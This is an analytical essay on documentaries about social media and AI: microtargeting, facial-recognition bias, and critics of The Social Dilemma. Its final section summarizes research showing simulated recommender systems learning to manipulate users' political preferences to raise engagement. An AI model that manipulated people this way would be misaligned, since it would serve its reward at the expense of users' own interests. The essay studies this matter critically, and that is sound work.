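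Other researchers have found a small benefit from tailoring messages. Ben Tappin and his colleagues reported in 2023 that matching ads to one trait helped, but according to MIT News, adding more traits didn't, which weakens any sales pitch based on 5,000 of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested chatbots on 76,977 people and found that personalization added 0.43 points, while telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.29.

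The best case for Cambridge Analytica's method comes from research on personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated ads as more persuasive when the style matched their personality, and estimated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a pop-up warning didn't remove the effect. But people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots, measures the two separately for that reason.

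Secret persuasion also has to reach people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved support by an estimated 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Four in ten people given the stealthy chatbot never encountered the argument. The study is only indirect evidence about 2016, because a campaign can show someone a Facebook ad repeatedly.

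A one-point effect could still decide a close election. But the evidence suggests that Cambridge Analytica misused people's data and gained far less power than it advertised. The filmmakers seem to have taken its claims more seriously than some of its own staff did.

Concentrating on one company also makes the problem look smaller than it was. Denham's letter describes how AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked for the Vote Leave campaign, found new people to target by giving Facebook a list of people and asking for users who resembled them. This was a standard Facebook product that any campaign could buy. In one scene, Kaiser shows a slide with the logo of Acxiom, a data broker, next to Facebook's. Privacy International's *Review of 'The Great Hack' documentary* criticizes the film for hinting at this wider trade without explaining it. Julian Wheatland, Cambridge Analytica's last chief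 executive, tells the filmmakers that a company like his was always going to exist, and that it's a shame it was his. He is probably right, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

### An error that somebody can count

*Coded Bias* begins with a problem Joy Buolamwini encountered as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. She was building a mirror that would project images onto her reflection, but the face-detection software worked badly on her dark skin. It worked when she put on a white mask.

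Buolamwini then tested this systematically with Timnit Gebru in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labeled each face by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. Then they ran the photos through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, and counted the mistakes in each group.

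| Error rate, 2018 | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The bottom row shows why companies could miss the problem. An overall error rate of 6.3% sounds tolerable, and most test collections of the time would have produced a lower one. If the faces had been 60% lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women, 15% darker-skinned men and 5% darker-skinned women, Microsoft's product would have had an error rate of about 2.3%.

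These figures are out of date. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon's product, which the first study hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is true but doesn't explain the gap in error rates between groups.

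In Coded Bias, Kantayya blames a wide range of people for decisions they made. Developers trained and tested facial recognition on unrepresentative sets of faces. London police used it on the street, where plainclothes officers stopped a 14-year-old schoolboy after a false match. A Brooklyn landlord wanted to install it at the front door until his tenants organized against him. A Houston school district judged its teachers with a formula they weren't allowed to inspect. Lawmakers had set few rules for these technologies, so Buolamwini asked Congress for some.

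Kantayya also gives a machine a voice. A synthetic voice reads messages from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. The first messages express delight at meeting humans, but they soon become abusive. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after users had taught it to post racist remarks. The voice is a creepy personification, but Tay really did produce these messages, based on what people had sent it, whereas a screenwriter invented the conversation between the three men Kartheiser plays. The voice therefore draws attention to the users who taught Tay and the company that released it, without suggesting that somebody inside the machine has a plan.

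### Witnesses who built it

In The New Republic, Elizabeth Pankova objected that Orlowski's The Social Dilemma lets its interviewees off, though they should know most about the plans behind social media. The film opens with them settling into their chairs and sipping coffee, which presents them as nervous, ordinary people, while an actor plays the villain. Pankova thought it a waste of money to hire an "algorithm guy" when several people who had built the algorithms were available.

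Pankova also has a deeper, political complaint. The speakers in *The Social Dilemma* blame a vague "system" and criticize Facebook's business model, but she says none of them asks whether profit-seeking companies should host most public discussion. Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee, says it's OK for companies to focus on making money. As the credits roll, the experts tell viewers to turn off notifications and delete apps, which leaves the audience to solve the problem. Pankova also noticed that the film, which is about software competing for attention, was doing very well on Netflix.

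Irina Raicu, who runs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, also disliked the three men but thought Pankova had missed what the insiders say. Asked who is responsible for addressing the harm, Tristan Harris says the platforms are. Many of the other insiders call for regulation, which Raicu considers significant because Silicon Valley had resisted it for so long. She reads the tips in the credits as what the experts do to protect themselves while they wait for lawmakers to act.

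Raicu is right about the interviews, and her reply refutes the claim that the film leaves everything to users. It doesn't fully answer the charge about blame, because Harris is saying who should repair the damage, and a company can have a duty to repair damage without anyone admitting who caused it. In the film, three imaginary people are still responsible for everything done to Ben.

On October 2, the day of Denham's letter, Facebook published *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), a seven-point rebuttal accusing the filmmakers of making social media a "convenient scapegoat" for complex problems. It argued that polarization is older than Facebook and that most posts people see come from friends and family and aren't political. It complained that the film ignored its work on misinformation and featured no current employees or experts who disagreed. It also pointed out that Netflix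 uses an algorithm to decide who should watch *The Social Dilemma*. Hamilton (2020) reports in *Facebook laces into Netflix documentary 'The Social Dilemma'* that Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist who didn't work for Facebook, broadly agreed with the rebuttal.

The complaint about missing viewpoints is reasonable. Current employees can seldom criticize their employer on camera, but Orlowski could have found independent skeptics. Facebook's evidence about time spent is weaker than it looks. The company said that its teams had no incentive to increase time spent, and that a 2018 change to News Feed had cut usage by 50 million hours a day, which is roughly two minutes for each of its about 1.4 billion daily users. Zuckerberg wanted the change to produce more comments and reshares, so the company was giving up some time spent to get a different kind of engagement. The change ended up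 rewarding angrier posts.

Pankova and Facebook may each be partly right, since they are talking about different things. The film blames platforms for much of society's trouble, probably too much, without placing much of that blame on anyone in particular.

### The critics who weren't surprised

Other reviewers asked why the people who built the products were explaining the problem. In a Slate essay republished by Portside as *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*, Pranav Malhotra argues that the film should have included the scholars Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan. He adds that Black women had warned about online abuse for years while companies ignored them. Many of the insiders say they never imagined that people would use their products as weapons, and Malhotra suspects that more diverse companies would have been less surprised.

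Ivana Bartoletti, who founded the group Women Leading in AI, was glad that the film had reached so many people, but in *Where Are The Women In Netflix's The Social Dilemma?* she accused it of making one man a savior while silencing the people it claims to defend. She counted less than a handful of women. This is a little unfair, because Raicu lists Shoshana Zuboff, Rashida Richardson, Renée DiResta, Cynthia Wong and the journalist Maria Ressa, and Cathy O'Neil appears as well. Still, former insiders get most of the attention, and Harris gets the most. In *'The Social Dilemma' Offers Fake Solutions to Real Problems*, Menick (2020) saw a new genre of documentary in which young, white, semi-retired tech workers regret what they made.

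The choice of witnesses affects what a film reveals as well as how fair it is. Insiders can describe what they intended and how it went wrong, but they are less likely to know who was already suffering. Roberts's book *Behind the Screen* is about the workers companies hire to remove harmful posts and what the job does to them, as Built In explains in a reading list. These workers sit at consoles and affect what appears in a feed. Orlowski left them out and invented three men who work in a similar room. Noble does appear in *Coded Bias*, where most of the experts are women and several of the people affected by the software speak for themselves.

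### Misuse, error and success

Cambridge Analytica's offense was mostly misuse. It acquired data it had no right to, and a regulator could respond by imposing fines, ordering deletion and pursuing the director. Blaming an identifiable wrongdoer works here because the wrongdoing can stop without anything else changing. It works less well for the targeting tools that Facebook sold to everybody, which worked as Facebook intended.

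The blame for biased performance falls on different people. Nobody at Microsoft needs to have meant darker-skinned women any harm. The product worked badly for them, the company hadn't checked it properly, and customers bought it without asking. An audit can show the failure, and better data can reduce it. But greater accuracy wouldn't solve every problem in *Coded Bias*. If the cameras in London never mistook one schoolboy for another, the police could still use them to check everyone who walked past, and would probably do so with more confidence.

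Ben's feed is a harder case because it isn't malfunctioning. Nobody stole his data, and the system would pass an accuracy test. If engineers doubled its accuracy in predicting what he will tap, it would bring him back to his phone sooner and show him videos that are harder to stop watching. Better predictions make this kind of harm worse, so the fault must lie in the objective, and with whoever chose it or kept it after learning its effects.

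The Social Media Collective's *More than tools* argues that users share the responsibility, since a feed does nothing without their taps and likes. Users do help cause what the feed does, but the company can change what the system maximizes and Ben can't. Tim Kendall, who appears in the film, helped make that kind of choice. He recalls thinking that advertising was the most elegant way for Facebook to make money.

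## 2020 to 2021: Critics and defenders argue over the three men

Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University admired the interviews in *The Social Dilemma* but thought the three men undermined them. In October 2020 she wrote that turning the algorithms into three versions of one "tech bro" was perhaps the filmmakers' most egregious choice. Orlowski cuts to the men saying "Shall we nudge? Nudge away!" after experts say in the interviews that an algorithm can do terrible things without anyone meaning harm, and that software trained on data makes choices very differently from a person.

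Raicu noticed another mismatch between the interviews and the drama. The technologists interviewed keep admitting that they are hooked on their own products, and one of them says "We are all lab rats," but the three men in the drama aren't hooked on anything.

Reviewers gave the software different personalities once it was portrayed as three men. Aiken (2020), in *The Social Diatribe*, described the men as "white coated scientists". Anne Collier of NetFamilyNews saw "three sociopaths at an instrument panel". The interviewer for Filmmaker, who liked the personification, now pictures "a desperate Trekkie whining for attention" when a notification sounds.

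Some critics found the scenes silly. Aiken, a psychologist who studies online behavior, thought they bordered on cartoonish. Robby Soave, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called them "uniformly bad" and said they made *Reefer Madness*, a famously hysterical 1930s film about marijuana, look subtle. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Raicu's fear that viewers would take the men for real people, because a viewer who laughs at them is unlikely to believe in them, but neither side had asked an audience.

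Critics who say the scenes misdescribe feeds are objecting to four things the men imply: that somebody means to do this to Ben, that they understand him, that they are paying attention to him in particular, and that they can reliably influence him. Critics tend to treat these as a single claim, but some are much easier to defend than others.

### "These three guys standing there"

In October 2020, the site OneZero published *'Social Dilemma' Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, an interview from Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. Kantrowitz raised the question of intent with Harris, the film's main interviewee.

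Kantrowitz began with criticism from two other journalists. Kevin Roose of The New York Times could imagine a believer in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal, watching the film and coming to believe in a cabal in California instead. Casey Newton of Platformer called the film's outlook a "cartoon super villain view of the world". Harris thought they had misread it. He said the film shows platforms that "have a mind of their own" and have become a "digital Frankenstein" that nobody understands, not ten insiders "mustache twirling all the way home to the bank". Harris answered the charge of conspiracy, but he still described the platforms as a character.

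Kantrowitz pointed out that viewers do see three guys discussing how to manipulate someone. Harris first defended the scenes as "really not far from the truth", saying that each man stands for something real. He described how Facebook's growth team built People You May Know, the feature that suggests friends. An early insider had told him that people left to themselves settled at around 150 friends, and that the company wanted more. Harris said the software therefore favored suggestions likely to keep someone coming back.

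Kantrowitz pressed the point, asking whether it was a disconnect to show three guys standing there if there is no cabal, only systems that people don't understand. Harris reminded him that he was a subject in the film, not its director, and then said, "I think that's a fair critique." He understood the script to be about "amoral algorithms", each maximizing its own goal. Harris said that if the character came across as twirling his mustache, maybe he himself hadn't picked up on it.

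So Harris defended the three jobs but mostly didn't defend portraying them as three men. He still gave the script too much credit, because one of the men asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and an amoral maximizer wouldn't ask that.

Orlowski doesn't seem to have meant the men to be amoral, either. In Westword's *The Social Dilemma Explores the Nightmare That Is Social Media*, the interviewer told him that the film felt like the malicious version of *Inside Out*, and he replied, "That's perfect". He told Science & Film that social media products are not neutral tools and "have their own intentions and their own goals". He may have been speaking loosely, since he told another audience that automated algorithms do the work. But the men's intentions seem to be part of his message as well as a dramatic device.

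### What somebody does intend

People can easily see malice where there is none. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). People who read news online see ads with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus, and might imagine an evil advertiser who enjoys disgusting millions of people. Narayanan thinks the cause is almost certainly software that maximizes clicks. Hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so a few morbidly curious people can make a disgusting one successful.

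If a million people see a picture of toenail fungus and 1,000 click, while a million others see a pleasant picture of shoes and 600 click, the software will favor the fungus. It treats the 999,000 people who winced the same as people who didn't notice the picture. Advertisers see which pictures get clicks and supply more of them, so people do choose the fungus, but they choose it to make money.

A feed still reflects people's intentions. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that business models drive feed designers' decisions. According to the longer paper, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds to lengthen sessions, increase engagement and bring people back more often because they can sell the attention. The three men want the same things. Orlowski also said of the big apps, in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes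 Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*, that "they were designed to get us to come back".

Designers can want people to come back without wanting to hurt them. Justin Rosenstein says in the film that his team wasn't thinking about teenage depression when they made the like button. NetFamilyNews quotes Jaron Lanier, another interviewee, as saying that "these guys didn't set out to be evil". Collier complains that the film assumes products affect users in the way companies intend. Narayanan goes further and argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of the systems they build.

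The critics are therefore right that the scenes put the intention in the wrong place and add a nasty relish to it. People at a company wanted users like Ben back on their phones. They didn't want him in particular, and the software that carried out their wish wasn't enjoying itself. (Whether software can have goals in some thinner sense is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.)

Facebook objected to the portrayal of its algorithm as "mad", but the word doesn't fit the three men, who are good at their jobs. Facebook said the algorithm "keeps the platform relevant and useful", which also gives the software a purpose, though a kinder one.

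### What the men understand

Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists. According to Narayanan, their expertise is useful for designing what users see and press, but very little human knowledge about what makes a good recommendation goes into ranking the feed. The software looks for patterns in records of behavior and has no common sense.

Narayanan uses a method called matrix factorization to show how prediction can work without understanding. The method became prominent after Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for a better way to predict film ratings. In the smaller version of his example below, 0 means a viewer didn't react to a video, 1 means a like and 2 means a heart.

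| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Viewer B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewer C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Viewer D | 1 | 1 | ? |

In each complete row, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the best guess for Viewer D is 2. A person might explain that the first video is funny, the second is informative, the third is both, and Viewer D enjoys both qualities. The software needs only the arithmetic, with no information about whether a video is funny or informative.

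Real tables are mostly empty and their patterns are only approximate, but the method can find hundreds or thousands of these unnamed hidden qualities. Netflix had about 18,000 videos at the time. Platforms with billions of posts can't run the calculation this way, so many use related methods that represent users and posts as points in a space, where closeness indicates similar tastes.

Recommendation algorithms can produce results that look like insight. Some years ago, Black Netflix users complained that the picture advertising a film to them would show two minor Black characters. The company replied that it didn't ask users about race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, because software can reconstruct something like race from viewing histories without anyone intending it to.

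The control room is misleading about this in two ways. The men talk about what Ben loves, which suggests more understanding than a real system has. They also notice only things about him that a person could put into words, while a real system can act on a pattern that has no name in any language. Three men chatting at a console can't convey how strange that is. Of the four claims, this seems the one the critics can be surest of.

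### A feed for one, and decisions for everyone

Narayanan phrases the question behind a ranking model as "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Growth takes a similar approach when he searches for Ben's doppelgangers, but the three men still spend their day focused on one boy.

They are right that there is a lot to know. Narayanan imagines someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, which is enough time to watch about 263,000 videos of 20 seconds each. If this person also skips as many videos as they watch, the company has over half a million records of their behavior, too many for three men to read.

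But a company can hold a file on someone without paying attention to them. Harris unintentionally gave Kantrowitz a good example when he mentioned Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former head of growth, who had said that the key to keeping new users was to get each of them to seven friends in ten days. The rule was the same for everybody, so nobody had to ask who the friends were or whether a particular fifteen-year-old would be better off without them.

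Most of the decisions behind this personal result aren't about Ben in particular, which affects what a viewer might do after watching. A parent who thinks that somebody is after Ben will want to get the phone away from him. A parent who realizes that thousands of similar teenagers probably got the same kind of notification about a former girlfriend may also want whoever sends it to stop.

### A 92.3% chance

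Soave thought that most of the interviewees had "an inflated regard for their tech accomplishments" and that they believed their inventions were too powerful for a human brain to resist. The economist David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution, offered himself as a counterexample. When he searches for something, Facebook soon shows him an ad for it, but usually he doesn't want that brand or has already decided against buying the thing. He guesses that 90% of that advertising is wasted on him.

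According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. TikTok is the exception, at a little over 5%. The 62.3% and 92.3% that the men calculate for Ben look very optimistic by comparison.

Low percentages add up, though. If Ben scrolls past 300 posts and has a 1% chance of tapping each, independently of the others, the chance that he taps at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

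So Ben is almost certain to tap something, but only because the software shows him hundreds of posts, not because it makes one brilliant guess. If engineers raise that 1% to 1.1%, Ben will tap one extra post about every three days and never notice. Across 100 million people who each see 300 posts a day, that is 30 million extra taps daily. Narayanan believes recommendation software is most powerful, and sometimes most dangerous, in its combined effect on many people. The film instead shows a system with great power over one boy.

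Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, calls criticism that exaggerates in this way "criti-hype". The critic accepts an industry's boasts about its own powers but presents them as a threat. This leaves the boasts unchallenged and may even help sales, since an advertiser who hears that Facebook can control minds might want to buy ads there. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype as "a kind of techno doomerism" and admits that Vice's own technology desk is often fond of it.

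The argument fits much of *The Social Dilemma*, as well as *The Great Hack*, whose makers believed Cambridge Analytica's marketing claims. But repeating a company's boast isn't always an error. In *The Social Dilemma*, Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard professor, says these companies sell certainty. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook advertising manager, asked why, in that case, he had spent all day building models of probability. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* replied that Zuboff was describing what the companies promise. It treats whether they deliver it as a separate question, and cites a study in which tracking people's behavior barely raised publishers' ad revenue.

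Vinsel's argument fits the first of two figures Harris gave Kantrowitz but not the second. The first is that recommendations account for more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube. YouTube used to boast about this, though Harris thinks it stopped after the backlash. The second is that 64% of the people who joined extremist groups on Facebook did so because of the site's recommendations. That figure came from an internal document leaked to The Wall Street Journal, so it wasn't marketing.

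However, neither number measures the power of recommendations to change where people go, because both record only how people arrived and not where they would have gone otherwise. If 64 of every 100 members joined a group through a recommendation, and 40 of those 64 would have found it by searching, the recommendations account for 24 members. If only 4 would have found it by searching, the recommendations account for 60, although the statistic is the same.

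Kantrowitz raised the harder case of WhatsApp, which has no ranked feed and no ads. Conspiracy theories still spread there as people forward messages. Harris answered that WhatsApp belongs to a company that depends on engagement and uses tricks such as read receipts, which make people feel guilty for not replying. That may be true, but it is an argument about ownership and design, and the three men in the control room would have no posts to choose on WhatsApp.

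Vinsel made a related complaint in a 2024 essay, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes. He criticized researchers who denounce harm in public but prefer to study emerging technologies that few people use yet. That criticism doesn't apply to Orlowski, since billions of people were already using feeds when he made the film.

### A picture or a person

John Naughton, who writes about technology for the Observer, defended the fictional strand in 2020 as necessary. He wrote that critics of these companies have to explain an experiment to the lab rats while the treats keep arriving, and that interviews alone won't do that. His argument gets some support from Raicu, who notes that many devoted users don't even know that an algorithm selects the posts they see.

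Orlowski wanted to "visualize the invisible" and let people feel what happens on the other side of the screen. The idea of the control room came about a year into production, from conversations with the film's interviewees about how to picture it. His interviewer at Science & Film, who had seen the film the day before, told him she was already second-guessing her habit of looking at her phone. He was delighted and said he hoped people would start asking what was "pulling the levers behind the scenes". She added that she felt uncomfortable but hadn't necessarily changed her behavior. Pixel Envy called the film mediocre and inaccurate but still thought it came close enough to the truth to make some users think twice.

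All of this supports the modest claim that some concrete image helps, which hardly anybody disputes. The film's critics use images too. Defending Orlowski's choice requires the stronger claim that the image had to be people with intentions.

Other explanations of algorithms have worked well without characters. Narayanan explains three kinds of feed with diagrams that follow a single post through a crowd. He also uses a pair of animated simulations in which a post starts in the same network of users, each with the same chance of passing it on, and luck alone makes it reach far more people in one run than in the other. In another simulation, the platform reduces users' chance of seeing a post. A 10% reduction changes almost nothing, while a 20% reduction cuts the post's reach to a tenth.

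Simple arithmetic explains the cliff edge. Suppose that everyone who sees a post brings it to 1.2 new people on average. Cutting that number by 10% leaves 1.08, so each round of sharing is still larger than the last. Cutting it by 20% leaves 0.96, so each round is smaller than the last and the post dies out. The control room can't show this, because nobody in the simulation decides the outcome. Edelson and her colleagues compare feeds to cars. Manufacturers build cars for different purposes and don't always make them as safe as they could, because safety can cost them money. This comparison keeps the blame on the manufacturer without attributing feelings to the machine.

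*The Big Short* is a fairer test than long essays about ranking, because readers of those essays have already decided to care and a Netflix audience hasn't. The film uses celebrities to explain mortgage bonds to people who had come to see Brad Pitt. The chef Anthony Bourdain puts fish he couldn't sell into a stew to show how banks repackaged bad loans as a new product. The singer Selena Gomez plays blackjack while onlookers bet on her hand and other people bet on those bets. The scenes have faces and jokes, but no actor plays a bond. The film made over $130 million and won an Oscar for its screenplay, so the strong claim can't be right as it stands.

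Orlowski could have borrowed the explanatory analogies as well as the interruptions. Bourdain might have stood beside a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant, where a sensor triggers orders for more of whatever people take. By closing time the belt would be full of fried shrimp, although no one planned a bad dinner. To represent a personal feed, each diner would have a separate belt stocked with what similar diners took. The owner could then walk in and explain why he counts the plates people take but doesn't ask how they feel afterwards.

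The film already contains something like this. Lanier asks viewers to imagine that Wikipedia gave each reader a different version of an article, adjusted for whoever was paying. His example takes under a minute and explains personalization better than the hologram does. Even so, he describes Wikipedia as calculating what it can do to change the reader a little. People slip into this way of talking when they try hard to be clear, which is perhaps the best evidence for Orlowski's side.

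The comparison with *The Big Short* is also limited, because that film's asides each last a minute or two and explain something static, while a cast of bankers and investors carries the plot. Orlowski chose a story about one boy and a process that works on him all day. A conveyor belt can't sustain a scene with Ben for half an hour, though characters probably could. Those characters still didn't need to know Ben or laugh about him. The film could have put three clerks in the same room who saw only columns of numbers and never learned that one column represented a boy.

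## From 2019: Whether a recommender can be said to want anything

A recommender that processes only numbers could still end up changing a user, if changing him improved the numbers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known claim of this kind in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He says the way to get clicks is to make users more predictable, rather than to show them things they already like, because software can then keep giving them things they will click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the results of what he calls "a few lines of code."

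If Russell is right, the three men in *The Social Dilemma* are less misleading than their critics think. The software would have something like a plan to change Ben, even though no employee had written one.

Tristan Harris argued along the same lines in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), saying that "the machines profit by making human beings more and more predictable". In an early 2023 talk with Aza Raskin, transcribed by The Singju Post, he used a science-fiction term, calling social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. He described social media as "curation AI" and chatbots as the second contact, "creation AI". He also said that no one had intended the harm. By November 2025, in the interview transcribed as The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he was describing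 a "narrow misaligned AI that went rogue".

"Narrow" means the software does one job, and "misaligned" means it pursues something other than what people want from it. Both words suit a feed that maximizes a poor proxy. "Rogue" doesn't fit, because a rogue disobeys and these feeds did what their engineers set them to do. "First contact" is also a poor fit because it implies meeting somebody.

### When changing the user pays

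Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to one person. Ordinary content earns 0.5 clicks each time, for a total of 5.0. Videos from an unfamiliar political movement earn only 0.4 for the first three steps, while he gets used to them, and 0.9 for the next seven:

$$3 \times 0.4 + 7 \times 0.9 = 7.5$$

A system that scores only the next click will pick the ordinary content, since 0.5 is higher than 0.4. It will make the same choice at every later step, so it will never learn how much reward the political videos could have brought. A system that plans ahead will pick the political videos. Engineers can build one with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps.

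A short planning horizon is enough to favor the political videos, which lead by 2.1 clicks to 2.0 after four steps. But the planner must also give later clicks enough weight. If the designers make each click worth half as much as the one before, the ordinary content wins, while at 60% the political videos win narrowly.

So Russell's claim follows if the content changes the user, the changed user clicks more, the designers have rewarded later clicks, and the software can find this pattern in its data. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), an economics-minded question on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted the last condition. It accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would find the pattern, but expected the gains from making people predictable to be too small to detect beside the much larger gains from giving people what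 they already wanted.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for radical feeds, which is that people click on extreme political content straight away. If the 0.4 in the example were 0.6, the short-sighted system would pick the political videos too. This would explain the user's radical feed without assuming that the software manipulates him.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a definition that separates the two cases. A system is exploiting its influence on users if it would recommend something different after being trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people like. In that world, the political videos in the original example would stay at 0.4 and earn only 4.0, so the planner would go back to ordinary content. By this definition, it was exploiting its influence. With a starting value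 of 0.6, it would choose the political videos in either world, so it wasn't.

The definition doesn't require anyone to decide what the software wants.

### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small recommender and trained it with a standard form of reinforcement learning. It made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on studies of real polarization, the researchers programmed simulated users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

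One user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave a centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, mostly what the centrist already liked.

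The system loses about 0.3 expected clicks each time it shows this user a right-wing article. Suppose that eight of these articles are enough to raise the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to 75%, the highest the researchers allowed. The system loses 2.4 expected clicks on those eight articles, then gains 5.25 over the last fifteen recommendations. Someone checking the feed halfway through would see it full of opposing views and might well approve.

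Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards, so the manipulation wasn't necessary for a good score, even though training repeatedly produced it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, measured what such a strategy does to the user. The researchers simulated people whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect to see more of. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. A system that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. The planner suited the tastes users had by the end, but when the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, it got −0.08 and the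 short-sighted system got 1.99.

When the researchers added a penalty for moving users too far, the planner's engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score measured by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. They also used a second comparison, which was how tastes would drift if a recommender chose at random. They call this the "natural" shift but admit that it is only an approximation. They don't suggest that a feed should keep everyone's tastes exactly the same.

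Choosing a standard is hard for reasons that have little to do with software. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell points out that reading the *Financial Times* also changes a person's preferences, and nobody wants to forbid that. Asking users won't settle the question either, because someone whom a feed has turned into an extremist now thinks he was deluded before and won't complain. Russell says he needs help from moral philosophers with this.

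Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that it is harder than it sounds to avoid this problem by building only short-sighted systems. They distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that a learning system can detect, and one that it acts on. A recommender may always be able to score better by changing its users, but it can't learn this if it never sees the later results.

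The researchers used a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, so a program that maximizes only its current score should never cooperate. Ordinary programs of this kind mostly passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop of training, which runs many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. With the outer loop, the programs often cooperated, although each copy still learned only from the current round. Copies that happened to cooperate were scoring higher when the outer loop compared them.

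They got a similar result with a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so users' interests were certain to change, but the outer loop made them change faster and further.

A company's A/B tests could work as an outer loop. If one version of a next-click ranker happens to change its users in a profitable way, it will tend to win a month-long test, even though it can't plan.

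### How much of this happens on real feeds

All three groups of researchers built simulations in which the recommender could change users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planner would act on the incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that. The studies show that fairly simple software can find the strategy Russell described, but they can't show that any feed has found it.

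Large companies do use the kind of training that could find it. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among those leading work on reinforcement learning for recommendations. In the discussion zdgroff started, another commenter pointed to Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to decide on notifications, the job Growth does when he tells Ben about Ana. The commenter couldn't tell from Facebook's paper whether a short-sighted method would have done just as well.

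X's published formula seems to count only short-term results, since the actions in its guide are all immediate responses to a post. The ranker is therefore unlikely to be deliberately planning far ahead, though A/B tests could still produce a similar effect more slowly.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Field experiments can show that a feed has changed people, but to test Russell's claim, someone would also have to show that the software learned to change them because doing so increased engagement. That probably requires a company's training records. Harris told Wiblin that outside researchers have neither the data nor the computing power, and compared the situation to Exxon owning every station that measures carbon dioxide.

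Russell had become more careful by the 2022 interview. He said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the companies keep the facts to themselves. The passage in the book that made the claim famous should have included a similar qualification.

### Which predictions come out right

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people could often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without asking what goes on inside it. He called this the intentional stance. You could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its chips or studying its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett held that if this method works reliably and in detail,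 there is no deeper fact about whether the system "really" believes anything.

John Searle, another American philosopher, disagreed. He pointed out that people call a lawn thirsty without believing that the grass desires water. He considered talk about what a computer wants to be figurative in the same way, however useful it may be.

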